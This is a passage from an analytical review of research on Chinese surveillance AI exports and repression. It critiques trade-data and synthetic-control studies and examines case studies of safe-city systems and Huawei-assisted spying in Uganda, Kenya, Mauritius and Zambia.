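If governments buy these systems to control their opponents, purchases should rise when those opponents protest. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports worldwide. They compared purchases in the year before the unrest with purchases two years before it, in the year it occurred, and one and two years after it. Their model compares each country with itself over time and removes changes that affected all countries in the same year.

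In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the probability of buying surveillance AI from China that year by 7.3 to 9.7 percentage points, depending on the controls. Standard errors ranged from 4.1 to 4.8 points, so the result is only just distinguishable from zero with added controls and not distinguishable without them. The economists found no comparable rise in mature democracies or in China's other advanced exports. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, but Chinese investment and construction did not.

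Purchases were close to normal two years before the unrest and in the two years after it. The economists read this as a sign that unrest causes the purchases, because countries already buying more each year would have shown a rise beforehand. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but annual data can't show the order of events within a year. A contract signed in January and protests that began in October fall in the same year, and a government may negotiate a large camera system for many months before signing. An election could also cause both protests and security spending.

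The evidence on earlier years is also limited. In the published comparison, only the estimate for two years before the unrest could show a rise in purchases. The January 2023 draft also included an estimate for the year just before the unrest, but its standard error was so large that purchases could have been much higher or much lower than usual.

The measure of unrest is also broad. It covers protests, assaults and mass violence, but also demands, disapproval, sanctions and investigations. A year of angry diplomatic exchanges could therefore count as unrest in a country that had no protests or violence.

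Beraja and colleagues report no such response to unrest in purchases from the United States. Their estimates for American exports, 11.0 to 23.6 points, are larger than those for Chinese exports, but the standard errors are about 14 to 15 points. If the two sets of results use the same scale, the data are too noisy to show that governments facing unrest turn to China in particular.

A government that buys cameras because of protests at home already wants them, so foreign training would at most teach its officials which product to ask for and how to run it.

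### Elections after the purchases

The economists next looked at what happened to elections in 46 autocracies and weak democracies. They compared an index of election quality in 2005–2007, before most of the deals, with the same index around 2020. The index was based on questions such as whether the opposition could run, the media were biased, there was violence, and monitors could attend.

Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during high-unrest years saw larger declines in the index. Purchases one standard deviation higher were associated with a fall of 0.556 (standard error 0.209), nearly as large as the index's standard deviation among these countries, about 0.6. The estimate for American exports is slightly larger, at −0.671, but with a standard error of 0.360 it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

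| Estimate (standard error) | Chinese exports | American exports |
|---|---|---|
| Lean toward autocracies and weak democracies | 0.222 (0.103) | −0.015 (0.077) |
| Purchases in the year of unrest, no added controls | 0.073 (0.041) | 0.110 (0.152) |
| Purchases in the year of unrest, all controls | 0.097 (0.048) | 0.236 (0.139) |
| Change in election quality | −0.556 (0.209) | −0.671 (0.360) |

Chinese and American exports clearly differ only in how much they lean toward less democratic buyers. For unrest and elections, the American estimates are at least as large as the Chinese ones but less certain. If elections also deteriorate in countries that buy American systems, the cause probably isn't specific to Chinese technology.

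Beraja and colleagues suggest that the purchases and the decline may be "joint outcomes of regimes' move towards greater political control", and they do not claim that the purchases caused the decline. Their other results fit that reading. In a year-by-year version of the model, purchases at an average level of unrest had no clear relationship with later election quality, and the decline appeared only where purchases coincided with high unrest. If the technology itself damaged elections, some of the harm should also appear after purchases in calmer years.

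Parts of the result are also weaker than the headline figure. For smart city systems alone, where governments are the explicit buyers, the estimate is −0.206, with a standard error of 0.240. The decline is largest on the questions about whether elections were peaceful, and there is no clear decline on those about whether elections were fair. One of the questions on peacefulness is whether riots and protests followed the vote. The index therefore partly measures unrest, and the economists had already used unrest to choose which purchases to count.

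### One democratization against five

Finally, the economists divided autocracies and weak democracies by how much Chinese surveillance AI they had imported during periods of high unrest. One of the 21 heavy importers (about 5%) became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 others (about 22%). This apparently large gap is based on only six transitions.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce this split. If imports had nothing to do with democratization and the six democratizing countries were scattered at random among the 44, the heavy importers would include exactly one of them about 10% of the time and none about 1.4% of the time. Results in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely, with five or six of them among the heavy importers, add about 7.4%. The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.19, which means that chance alone would produce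 a split at least this unlikely nearly one time in five. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 to call a result statistically significant.

A larger sample would not solve the selection problem. Governments that respond to protests by buying surveillance systems may be the ones most determined to stay in power, and they might have avoided democratization even without the cameras. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and suggest that surveillance AI, weapons imports and damage to elections may together entrench autocratic rule.

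### Missing deals and newer data

All these results depend on companies announcing their sales. To test their search, the economists reread 206 sources about Google that their program had rejected, and found only two real deals. This shows that the program recognizes deals that somebody has written about, but it can't detect unannounced ones. IPVM argued that Huawei and IBM ranked high in Feldstein's index largely because they documented their projects better than other companies, and the larger dataset has some of the same bias.

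Selective disclosure could bias the comparison between regimes in either direction. American companies may keep quiet about sales to autocrats, which would make American exports look more democratic than they are. The economists point out that companies do announce such sales, such as an American company's deal with Kuwait. They also repeated some of their comparisons without the United States and found similar results. But Chinese companies may also publicize contracts with friendly governments and keep quiet about customers in democracies where Chinese equipment is controversial. If so, the data will exaggerate China's lean toward autocracies. Unannounced sales of Hikvision cameras in rich democracies would have the same effect.

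The data also count a national camera network and a small company's purchase as one deal each, and most of the models use only whether a sale took place. Contract values are available for about 5% of the deals. Among those, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese contracts and $21.5 million for others.

China accounted for 15% of the deals, but in 2022 Feldstein put the combined share of just two Chinese companies, Hikvision and Dahua, at "nearly 40 percent" of the global market for surveillance cameras. Distributors sell many cameras without any announcement, so a count of deals may understate how much Chinese equipment is in use. However, the market figure also includes ordinary cameras without AI and cameras in shops and parking lots that no government watches.

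The recorded deals end in 2021, before China launched the Global Security Initiative and three years before its first AI workshop for developing countries. They therefore cannot show whether countries bought Chinese systems after sending officials to those workshops.

Researchers could look for such a link with earlier training. Uganda bought a Huawei system after company employees had encouraged its security officials to study one in Algiers, but this one case does not show how often visits lead to sales. Greitens, Kardon and Waltz list China's police training by country, and their dataset covers the whole period of the trade records. Combining it with the deals would let researchers test whether, among governments with similar incomes, regimes and levels of unrest, those whose officers had trained in China bought more often afterward.

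## Statistical estimates of the effect on repression

Trade records show who bought surveillance systems, but not whether the purchases made buyers more repressive. The most direct estimate of that effect comes from Carter and Carter (2025), two political scientists at the University of Southern California. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* compares governments that received technology from Huawei with estimates of how those governments would have behaved without it. They found that online repression rose in autocracies, but found no clear change in democracies.

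### Huawei projects and four measures of repression

The projects come from AidData, a research lab at William & Mary that tracks Chinese development finance. It recorded 153 Huawei projects worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Communications projects account for about 90% of the value and energy projects for most of the rest. Indonesia received the most, $391 million, including a single $300 million credit to a state-owned telecommunications company. A "transfer" in this study could therefore be a police camera system, a mobile network or a power supply.

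Many Huawei deals are missing from the study's data. Carter and Carter cite figures showing that Huawei had installed safe city systems in 700 cities in more than 100 countries by 2019. Its contracts often include confidentiality clauses, so the study probably treats some countries that had Huawei technology as having none. Carter and Carter argue that this makes their estimates too low, which is correct if the secret deals had much the same effects as the known ones.

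The study measures repression with country experts' ratings from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project. The experts rate how often a government blocks political content online, how often it shuts down the internet, how thoroughly it monitors political content on social media, and how likely it is to arrest people for political posts. Higher scores mean more repression. None of the four measures covers facial recognition or street cameras, so the study provides only indirect evidence about surveillance AI, with social media monitoring the closest measure.

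### How synthetic control works

Synthetic control estimates what would have happened to a country without some event, here a Huawei transfer, by combining data from countries that did not experience it. The repression scores below are invented and range from 0 to 10. Country A receives a Huawei network at the start of year 4, and countries B and C never do.

| Invented scores | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
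|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Country B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Country C | 6 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Synthetic A (¾ B + ¼ C) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Neither B nor C resembles A on its own, so the researcher looks for the mixture of the two that best reproduces A's scores, using only years 1 to 3. Three quarters of B plus one quarter of C matches those scores exactly. In year 1, for example, ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3.

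The researcher then applies the same weights to B and C in years 4 and 5, which gives estimated scores of 4 and 5 for A without the network. A's actual scores were 5 and 7, so the estimated effect is 1 point in year 4 and 2 points in year 5, an average of 1.5. Simply comparing A's scores before and after the network would have given 2.3 points, because it would have included the increase that also occurred in the mixture of B and C.

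Carter and Carter used a generalized version of the method that can handle many countries with transfers in different years. It estimates trends shared by countries without transfers, such as the spread of smartphones, and how strongly each recipient followed those trends before its first transfer. It then uses both to project the recipient's later scores. The final estimate is the average gap between actual and projected scores across all recipients and years. Carter and Carter compared autocracies that received transfers only with autocracies that had no recorded transfers, and did the same for democracies. They required at least five years of data before a transfer and adjusted for protests, coups, elections, income and access to electricity.

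The method can't correct for a decision to repress that coincides with the deal. Suppose A's president decides in year 4 to crush the opposition, and signs the Huawei contract and orders the arrests in the same month. The estimated effect would still be 1.5 points even if the equipment were never delivered. This kind of selection is hard to rule out because governments rarely announce such decisions beforehand.

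### The estimates

Carter and Carter count a country as a recipient from the first year it receives a transfer above a threshold value. They tried five thresholds, from $250,000, which 40 countries reached, to $10 million, which 19 reached. The table gives the results for the $1 million threshold, close to the median transfer, with standard errors in brackets.

| Change in V-Dem score after a transfer | Autocracies | Democracies |
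|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
| Arrests for political content | 0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) |

The average filtering score is 0.94 for autocracies, about the level of Uganda in 2021, and −1.28 for democracies, about the level of Canada or France. An increase of 0.399 is 18% of the gap between those averages. Carter and Carter put the effects on filtering, shutdowns and monitoring at 20% to 25% of the corresponding gaps, and the effect on arrests at about 10%. The effects took a year or two to appear and then held steady or grew.

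The estimates are larger for larger transfers. For filtering, the estimate rises from 0.279 at the lowest threshold to 0.481 at the highest. This is consistent with the equipment causing the repression, but a government intent on control might also sign bigger contracts.

The study does not establish that there is no effect in democracies, though its result is often summarized that way. For social media monitoring, the 95% range for democracies runs from about −0.06 to 0.47, which includes both zero and the estimate for autocracies. The two monitoring estimates differ by 0.192, with a standard error of about 0.21, so chance could easily explain the difference. The evidence is much firmer for filtering and shutdowns, where the differences are about three times their standard errors. The study therefore supports a difference between regimes in internet filtering and shutdowns, but not in social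 media monitoring.

Carter and Carter also describe the effects in democracies as minimal, at about 3% of the distance between regimes. That figure fits the filtering estimate, but the monitoring estimate is nearer 10% when calculated from the average scores for 2000.

### What the checks reveal

Several of the checks support the main finding. Wider access to the internet, broadband or telephones had no detectable effect on repression, so the Huawei result doesn't seem to be a general effect of wider connectivity. In their *Online Appendix*, Carter and Carter (2024) change the dividing line between autocracies and democracies or the minimum number of earlier years, and the estimates for filtering and shutdowns in autocracies stay positive and statistically significant.

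The monitoring estimates are less stable. The main analysis separates democracies from autocracies at 0.42 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. The appendix reports results for five other ways of separating them, and under three of these the monitoring estimate is larger for democracies than for autocracies. With a cutoff at a Polity score of 0, for instance, the estimate is 0.368 for democracies and 0.168 for autocracies, although the figure for democracies is much less precise.

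The monitoring result for autocracies also depends on the statistical method. Difference-in-differences, an alternative to synthetic control, compares the change in recipients with the change in other countries over the same years, assuming that both would otherwise have followed parallel paths. Carter and Carter have reasons to prefer synthetic control, which does not need that assumption. With difference-in-differences, the monitoring estimate for autocracies falls to 0.041, with a standard error of 0.064, and is not statistically distinguishable from zero, while the effects on filtering, shutdowns and arrests remain.

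Experts who know that a country has many Chinese projects might assume that its government spies on people and score it accordingly. To test this, Carter and Carter replaced Huawei transfers with Chinese development aid, weapons and official loans, and reported no evidence that these raised repression. But five of the 24 estimates in their table are positive and significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. In autocracies, Chinese official loans are associated with more monitoring (0.309) and more arrests (0.186), and both estimates are close to those for Huawei transfers. Either the experts are reacting in part to China's presence, or Huawei projects are a marker of closer relations with Beijing in general.

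Carter and Carter also repeated the analysis with Freedom House's internet freedom scores. After a transfer of at least $1 million, autocracies lost about 3.2 points overall and democracies gained about 1.8. But the sample is small, just over 300 country-years, and at that threshold the model had only one earlier year to match for democracies. At the $250,000 threshold, democracies instead lost 3.2 points.

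The last check hides some of the years before each transfer and tests whether the model predicts the scores for those years correctly. The predictions did not differ significantly from the real scores, which is the desired result. A companion test checks whether the data can rule out a sizable difference, and a low p-value would show that they can. The appendix reports p-values from 0.161 to 0.327, which are too high to rule out that recipients were already departing from their projected paths before the technology arrived. The appendix mistakenly treats these high values as favorable.

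### The earlier study of Africa

The global article grew out of Carter and Carter's (2022) working paper on Africa, *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, which covers 84 Huawei projects worth nearly $400 million in 32 countries. Autocracies received 81% of the money. Cameroon and Chad each received more than all of Africa's democracies combined.

Across the paper's three methods, repression in autocracies generally rises after transfers, most clearly after large ones. With synthetic control, all four effects are distinguishable from zero at a threshold of $10 million, but none is at $500,000. Only seven autocracies and three democracies reached the $10 million threshold, so a few governments could account for much of the result.

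For democracies, difference-in-differences gives an increase in shutdowns of 0.468 (standard error 0.124), while synthetic control gives a small and very uncertain decrease. Carter and Carter acknowledge that transfers may have led to more shutdowns in these countries, but the sample includes three democracies, too few to tell whether they did.

In the Africa paper, an increase in repression one year did not predict a transfer of Huawei technology the next. It should have if governments sought the technology after deciding to become more repressive, so the simplest version of selection is less likely. The test would still miss a government that planned a crackdown and bought the equipment first. The paper also found no effect on large-scale violent repression, which fits the idea that digital tools help governments pick out individuals.

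### Regime type or what comes with it

Carter and Carter attribute the contrast between regimes to leaders' motives and constraints. Autocrats fear mass protest more than they used to. In sub-Saharan Africa, the share of autocrats' departures due to elections, revolts, term limits and other popular pressure rose from 25% in 1960–1989 to 68% in 1990–2021. Elected leaders have more to gain from better phone service, and legislatures, courts and journalists can punish them for spying. Such constraints operated in Costa Rica, a democracy and the fourth-largest recipient. Its president created a unit that collected confidential personal data, prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, and the president disbanded the unit.

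That explanation is plausible, but the main analysis does not test it. The analysis finds different results for two groups of countries, and any other difference between the groups could also produce them. Democracies are richer on average, and they may also have bought different things. Carter and Carter lacked details of the contracts, so they used the value of a transfer as a proxy for its content. They expect a safe city project to enable more repression than computer training for students. If autocracies ordered command centers while democracies ordered rural phone masts, regime type would affect what governments bought, and the results would be weak evidence of how democracies and autocracies use identical equipment.

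The best evidence on this point comes from comparisons among democracies. Carter and Carter let the effect of a transfer vary with the strength of particular institutions. For social media monitoring and the rule of law, which V-Dem scores from 0 to 1, the model is:

effect = 1.426 − 1.780 × rule of law

After a transfer, monitoring would rise by about 0.54 in a democracy with a score of 0.5, more than the average for autocracies. At 0.8 the effect is close to zero, and at 0.9 it is slightly negative. The pattern is similar for freedom of association and for the absence of harassment of journalists. Free and fair elections make a clear difference to filtering but not to monitoring or shutdowns.

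This suggests that "democracy" is partly a proxy for courts, associations and a free press, since elections alone do not protect people from surveillance. It fits Erie and Streinz's view that local institutions determine the effects of imported technology. However, Carter and Carter tested the institutions one at a time, and countries with strong courts usually also have a free press and higher incomes, so the effect of each is hard to separate. V-Dem's experts also score both institutions and repression, so an expert who sees a government spying on its critics may give it a lower rule-of-law score for that reason.

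### Why the buyers look different in two studies

Carter and Carter find that autocracies are no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei transfers. Using the trade records described in the previous section, Beraja and colleagues find that China's surveillance AI exports go disproportionately to less democratic buyers. These findings can both be true because the studies count different things.

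The trade records cover sales of facial recognition and smart city systems by many Chinese companies, while AidData's records cover everything Huawei supplied under Chinese development finance, mostly telecommunications. Every government needs phone networks, so even if camera sales favored autocracies, the pattern could disappear in a total made up mostly of telecommunications equipment. AidData's records also end in 2017, four years before the trade records do.

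How the studies compare countries probably matters even more. In the raw data, nearly 70% of the value of Huawei's transfers goes to autocracies once Indonesia is left out. The correlation with autocracy disappears when Carter and Carter control for population, income, Chinese aid and several other characteristics at once. Poor, populous countries that already receive Chinese aid get more from Huawei, and many of them are autocracies. Beraja and colleagues tested buyers' characteristics only one at a time, so their tests cannot separate regime type from poverty. The studies disagree more about whether regime type explains the purchases than about which countries buy.

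The two studies also measure instability differently. Carter and Carter use coup attempts and find no link to Huawei transfers, while Beraja and colleagues use news reports of unrest and find that purchases rise with it. Coup plots and protests give a president different reasons to buy surveillance technology, and street cameras are more useful against protests.

Researchers could settle the matter by running one model, with the same years and controls, on the safe city projects from both datasets. Until someone does, the finding that regime type does not drive Huawei transfers should not count as evidence about facial recognition, nor should the tilt in the trade records count as evidence about telecommunications.

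### A thesis that challenges the digital authoritarianism view

*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a thesis from the University of Chicago's Committee on International Relations, argues that writers on this subject greatly overstate China's export of repression. It combines United Nations trade statistics, GDELT event data, and data from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that has mapped Chinese technology companies abroad. It finds that the buyers are ideologically diverse and that there is little sign Chinese surveillance products reduce popular unrest. Protest may even increase in the short term. The thesis argues that China sells the technology because it is good at making it and wants closer relations with the buyers, whose reasons for wanting it are fairly benign.

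The finding on protest contradicts Carter and Carter less than it seems to, because the thesis estimates the effect on protest and Carter and Carter estimate the effect on repression. A government can arrest more people for political posts while crowds stay the same size or grow. In their appendix, Carter and Carter also tested whether Huawei transfers affected protests and found no effect distinguishable from zero, in autocracies or democracies. Both works therefore found little evidence that the technology reduces protest.

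The possible short-term increase has an alternative explanation. If governments buy cameras during unrest, as the trade records suggest, some of that unrest will continue after the cameras arrive and will appear to be caused by them. Customs categories also group goods by type, so trade statistics may not distinguish police cameras from supermarket cameras.

A company can sell to every kind of government and still sell disproportionately to autocracies. Trade flows can't support the claim about motives, since a sale looks the same in customs records whether the seller wanted profit, friendship or influence. But the repression estimates don't rule out the thesis's point that harm to citizens doesn't require a Chinese plan to cause it.

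An adviser and a committee approved the thesis, while a journal published Carter and Carter's article, which came with data that others can use to repeat the analysis. The university restricts access to the full thesis, and the public abstract gives no effect sizes or margins of error. The thesis therefore deserves less weight than the article, and its result on protest is best treated as a hypothesis. It could still be right, and the article's appendix supports its skepticism about unrest.

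### No direct estimate for training

All these studies estimate the effects of equipment or money. In the global data, education is the second most common kind of Huawei project, and Carter and Carter note that many of these projects are government training programs that accompany equipment. But they put education at 0.01% of the total value, or about $160,000, below the lowest threshold for counting a country as a recipient. The figure may be a mistake, because the Africa paper puts education at 3% of the value in Africa alone, or about $12 million. Either way, a short course would almost never reach a threshold on its own. The estimates could include the effect of training that accompanied a large project, but not separately from the effect of the hardware.

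There appears to be no published estimate of how Chinese police courses or AI seminars affect repression in the countries that send trainees. The nearest studies concern American military training. *Soft Training, Hard Repression*, by Romero and Martin, examines the School of the Americas, a US facility that trained close to 2,000 Latin American military personnel a year for four decades. It uses differences in where trained commanders served as a near-natural experiment. It finds that commanders who had attended the school weakened democratic institutions and increased operations against civilians, including forced disappearances, without gaining any advantage over armed groups.

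Romero and Martin found that the school's declassified manuals blurred the line between fighting insurgents and controlling the population, though they contained no explicit instruction to target civilians. This is the best evidence that a course can contribute to repression without openly teaching it, which is also the worry about safe city seminars that never mention warrants. But it concerns army officers who commanded troops, many in countries at war with guerrillas. Officials who return from two weeks of lectures on smart cities have far less power to act on what they learned.

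Explicitly teaching human rights doesn't reliably reduce repression. Martinez Machain (2024) studied American military training with a human rights focus, using global data and a new set of Latin American records. Security forces in recipient countries showed more respect for human rights only in very limited cases. Both studies examine American training, so they can't show whether Chinese training has larger or smaller effects.

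Synthetic control would be hard to apply to Chinese police training. Greitens, Kardon and Waltz found trainees from 138 countries, so few untrained countries remain for comparison, and those are probably unusual. Romero and Martin's approach of comparing commanders within countries is more promising. A researcher could measure how repression changes in a police district after a chief trained in China arrives, and compare that with changes in districts whose chiefs had no such training. This would require trainees' names and later postings, which recipient governments hold and could release without asking Beijing.

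## Case studies of surveillance systems in use

Country studies can show what a particular police force did with a particular system, while cross-country estimates give an average change in repression. The widest set of country studies is *Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, which the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) in Britain published in March 2026. Its editors are Tony Roberts, a digital rights researcher, and Wairagala Wakabi, who directs CIPESA, an African organization that works on internet policy. Researchers from the African Digital Rights Network, a group of activists, analysts and academics, studied systems that recognize faces or license plates in public places in Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

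### What eleven governments bought

The 11 governments have spent at least $2 billion on these systems. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) lists Nigeria first with over $470 million, then Mauritius with $456 million and Kenya with $219 million. Mauritius has only about 1.3 million people, so it spent roughly $360 per resident, compared with about $2 in Nigeria. The true total is higher because the researchers found no figures for two countries and only incomplete public accounts for the other nine.

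By 2025, governments in 10 African countries had installed 35,542 smart cameras, about 10,000 of them in Nigeria, according to Tech Digest's *Nigeria leads Africa in AI surveillance spending with $470 million outlay*. The researchers also studied Zimbabwe but had no number for it. Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, usually with Chinese loans, and companies from nine other countries, including South Korea, Israel, the United States and France, also sold equipment. The report is subtitled *Mapping Chinese AI Surveillance Across 11 Countries*, and because the researchers set out to map Chinese systems, China's large share here may not hold for the rest of Africa.

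Wakabi said in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* that Chinese suppliers typically offer cameras, software, training and continuing technical support in one package. Camera operators may use this training more than any other.

Almost none of the 11 African countries has a law specifically on public cameras, facial recognition or AI, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. Most have general data protection laws, but Wakabi considers none of the 11 legal frameworks adequate. The editors want governments to pass laws that define permitted uses, limit how long suppliers may keep data, and require a judge's approval for some kinds of monitoring.

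Roberts and Wakabi conclude that governments often turn the systems on their opponents, but the evidence is much stronger in some countries than in others. Uganda's police have confirmed doing this. Wakabi says that Zimbabwe's authorities use facial recognition against dissent, while the institute's summary mentions only government critics' fears of this. In Mozambique, the researchers found cameras in places where the opposition is concentrated. But opposition parties in many African countries do best in large cities, where crime and traffic are also heaviest, so a police force with no political motive might have chosen many of the same streets.

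The Open Society Foundations, which supports civil liberties groups, funded the report, and many of the report's researchers campaign on these issues. This is a reason to check their interpretations, but it casts little doubt on the spending figures, which come from public accounts.

### Whether the cameras reduce crime

Governments justify safe city systems as a way to fight crime and terrorism. The IDS researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced either, and court records did not show significant numbers of prosecutions based on camera footage. One of the editors told ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, that the researchers had not seen any of the 11 countries try to measure whether its system worked. This weakens the finding, because a government that doesn't measure crime around its cameras will produce no evidence of success even if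 the cameras help.

Huawei claimed a 46% fall in crime in Kenya. Jili (2022), in *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)*, compared that claim with Kenyan police reports, which did not show a drop of that size.

Even an accurate figure of this kind could mislead, because cities often buy cameras after an unusually bad year. Suppose a district normally has 100 robberies a year, and a gang raises that to 150. The city installs cameras, the gang moves on, and the next year there are 105 robberies. The vendor can truthfully advertise a 30% fall, although the cameras did nothing. Kenya ordered its system in 2014, the year after gunmen killed 67 people at Nairobi's Westgate shopping mall, so the same problem could arise there.

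Better studies compare streets that get cameras with similar streets that don't. Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues reviewed 40 years of such research in 2019 and found that cameras reduced crime by about 13%. They found the largest effect in car parks and no significant effect on violent crime. Most of the studies examined ordinary cameras in Britain and the United States, so they provide little evidence about facial recognition in Lagos. But they suggest that a camera network could deter car thieves and still have no effect on the terrorism and violent crime that governments cite when they buy one.

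American systems have the same measurement problem. In 2016, Cape Town first piloted ShotSpotter, a US system that uses microphones to detect gunfire and is supposed to alert police within 60 seconds. The city council stopped using it in mid-2026 and said it was reviewing whether to renew the contract. Ten years after the pilot, it was still unclear what the system had achieved, according to allAfrica's *Did Cape Town's Gunshot Detection System Work?* (2026).

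### Uganda, Kenya and Mauritius

Uganda, Kenya and Mauritius all bought Huawei equipment for their police, and all three have general data protection laws. They differ a good deal in how easily courts and voters can restrain the government.

| | Uganda | Kenya | Mauritius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The police | The police, through the phone company Safaricom | Mauritius Telecom, for the police |
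| Reported spending | $126 million on the Huawei system | $219 million on all smart city surveillance | $456 million on all smart city surveillance |
| Data protection law | 2019 | 2019 | 2017 |
| Reported use against critics | Police confirmed using cameras to find protesters in 2020 | Researchers report monitoring of activists in the 2024 and 2025 protests | Journalists arrested, but no published link to the cameras |

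Uganda's government contracted Huawei in 2018 to install cameras with facial recognition in major cities and on highways. In Kampala alone, the system had 83 operating centers, 522 operators and 50 commanders, according to ADF's *‘Safe City’ Tech Could Lead to Loss of Privacy*. President Yoweri Museveni tested it by asking without warning for live pictures from a road 33 miles outside the capital, and the operators supplied them. The contract is secret. Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda* questions whether the purchase was legal and describes police plans to connect the cameras to the tax, identity and immigration agencies.

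In November 2020, two months before a presidential election, police arrested the opposition candidate and pop star Bobi Wine (Robert Kyagulanyi). Protests followed, and at least 54 people died. Police arrested more than 800 and said publicly that they had used the Huawei system to locate some of them. Human Rights Watch's *Rights Concerns Over License Plate Tracking* (2023) reports that police confirmed using both facial and license plate recognition. It also documented arbitrary arrests and unlawful detention of alleged protesters in this period.

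This evidence is some of the best in the field because it comes from the police who ran the system. It does not show how many of the arrests depended on cameras, or whether the police were looking for people who had looted shops or for anyone who had marched. Supporters of the system argue that Uganda's police are short of staff, rely heavily on witnesses and take a long time to build cases.

Ugandan law already required a judge's warrant to intercept private communications, but the camera network operates without judicial oversight, according to CHRGJ, a human rights center at New York University. *PRC Influence on Uganda Digital Rights* (ICTworks, 2024), a brief from Wakabi's organization, explores whether China's example may be inspiring repressive Ugandan laws. Uganda also signed a ten-year contract with a Russian company in 2021 to put trackers on every vehicle in the country, which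 suggests that it would continue to seek surveillance technology if it lost any one supplier.

Kenya has stronger courts. In October 2021 its High Court ruled that the government had introduced a new digital identity card illegally, because it had not first assessed the risks to privacy as the 2019 data protection law required. But the ruling did not affect the police camera network, which Safaricom and Huawei had built years before that law existed.

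The case against Kenya's cameras comes from the protests of 2024 and 2025, in which mostly young people opposed new taxes and then police violence. CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a law firm's summary of the IDS findings, reports that the authorities monitored activists during the protests and that several were later abducted. The abductors could have found them without the cameras. *Telecoms, Ubiquitous Surveillance and State Crime* (Shabibi, 2026), a study published with the Kenya Human Rights Commission, describes how security forces use phone network data to trace people's past movements, follow them live and identify their contacts. Phones reveal their owners' locations all day, including on streets with no cameras.

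Protesters also faced online attacks that did not require a safe city system or a foreign training course. Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* (2025) describes paid disinformation campaigns, threats, and AI-generated pornographic images of young women. Other posts claimed that abduction survivors had staged their abductions.

According to AidData, the government of Mauritius received an unsolicited bid for a safe city, and Huawei signed the contract in December 2017. Mauritius Telecom, which is partly state-owned, then borrowed $73.7 million from China's Export-Import Bank to pay for part of the project. The $456 million figure in the IDS report is about six times the loan, presumably because it includes other costs. Huawei's *Safe Mauritius, the Inspiration for Heaven* describes a single pool that stores video, images,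 voice recordings and database records for shared use.

Kasenally (2022), in *Is Digitalization Endangering Democracy in Mauritius?*, warned that the project could hasten the erosion of the country's democracy. Shinn (2023) summarizes Kasenally's account of the decline already under way, including arbitrary arrests of journalists, political use of the police and the closure of some private radio stations. The 4,000 cameras arrived in the same years, but the timing alone does not link them to the decline, and there is no published case of police using them to find a Mauritian journalist.

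Phone taps caused a scandal in October 2024, when an anonymous account posted secret recordings of politicians, journalists and others. The government responded by blocking social media but lifted the ban within a day or so. In the November election, the opposition alliance won 60 of the 62 directly elected seats.

The three cases fit the view that local institutions at least partly determine how a government uses imported technology. Ugandan police could announce what they had done without fearing a court or an election, while the government of Mauritius lost power soon after its surveillance became public. But Mauritius spent by far the most, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that democratic institutions limit the size of such systems. A government that fears its voters also has more reason to hide misuse, so the shorter list of abuses in Mauritius may partly reflect better secrecy.

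### Huawei technicians in Kampala and Lusaka

The Wall Street Journal article *Huawei Technicians Helped African Governments Spy on Political Opponents* (Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin, 2019) reported the most direct evidence linking a vendor's staff to repression. The evidence dates from 2018 and 2019.

Ugandan police officers say their cyber unit tried and failed to read the messages of Bobi Wine's circle, then asked the Huawei engineers who worked alongside them for help. By their account, the engineers got into Wine's WhatsApp group, and police then blocked his planned rallies and arrested him and dozens of supporters. The spyware came from an Israeli company, according to The Chronicle's *Huawei technicians help governments in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*, so Huawei contributed its engineers' skill.

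In Zambia, Huawei staff reportedly helped the authorities get into the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site and had criticized President Edgar Lungu. They also used phone data to locate the bloggers for the police units sent to arrest them.

Most of this comes from security officials who worked directly with the Huawei staff and whom the Journal did not name. Its reporters also saw internal Ugandan police documents that named the engineers. The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019) reports that Zambia's ruling Patriotic Front also described Huawei's help publicly, writing on Facebook in April 2019 that "Chinese experts at Huawei have managed to track" the bloggers, together with the police. The party was proud of the arrests and had no obvious reason to invent the help, although it might have exaggerated it to frighten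 other critics.

Huawei rejected the allegations completely and said it had "never been engaged in 'hacking' activities". Both governments also denied the story, according to SecurityWeek. The Journal did not find that Huawei executives in China knew of or approved the work, and it found no evidence of spying for Beijing. This matters for the digital authoritarianism view because two engineers helping a customer does not by itself show a company policy or a state campaign.

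No court appears to have tested the claims since then. Uganda's police later confirmed using Huawei cameras against protesters, which makes the earlier story more plausible but does not confirm any hacking. Despite the surveillance in Zambia, Lungu lost the 2021 presidential election to the opposition leader, Hakainde Hichilema, by almost a million votes.

These two episodes come closer than any others to on-the-job training that led to repression, but "training" is an imperfect description. Published accounts don't establish whether the officers learned to break into the group themselves or Huawei's engineers did it for them as a service. The officers already wanted to read Wine's messages when they asked for help, so they did not learn that aim from Huawei. They may have learned that a large international company would treat spying on a politician as a routine support request.

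### Venezuela's fatherland card

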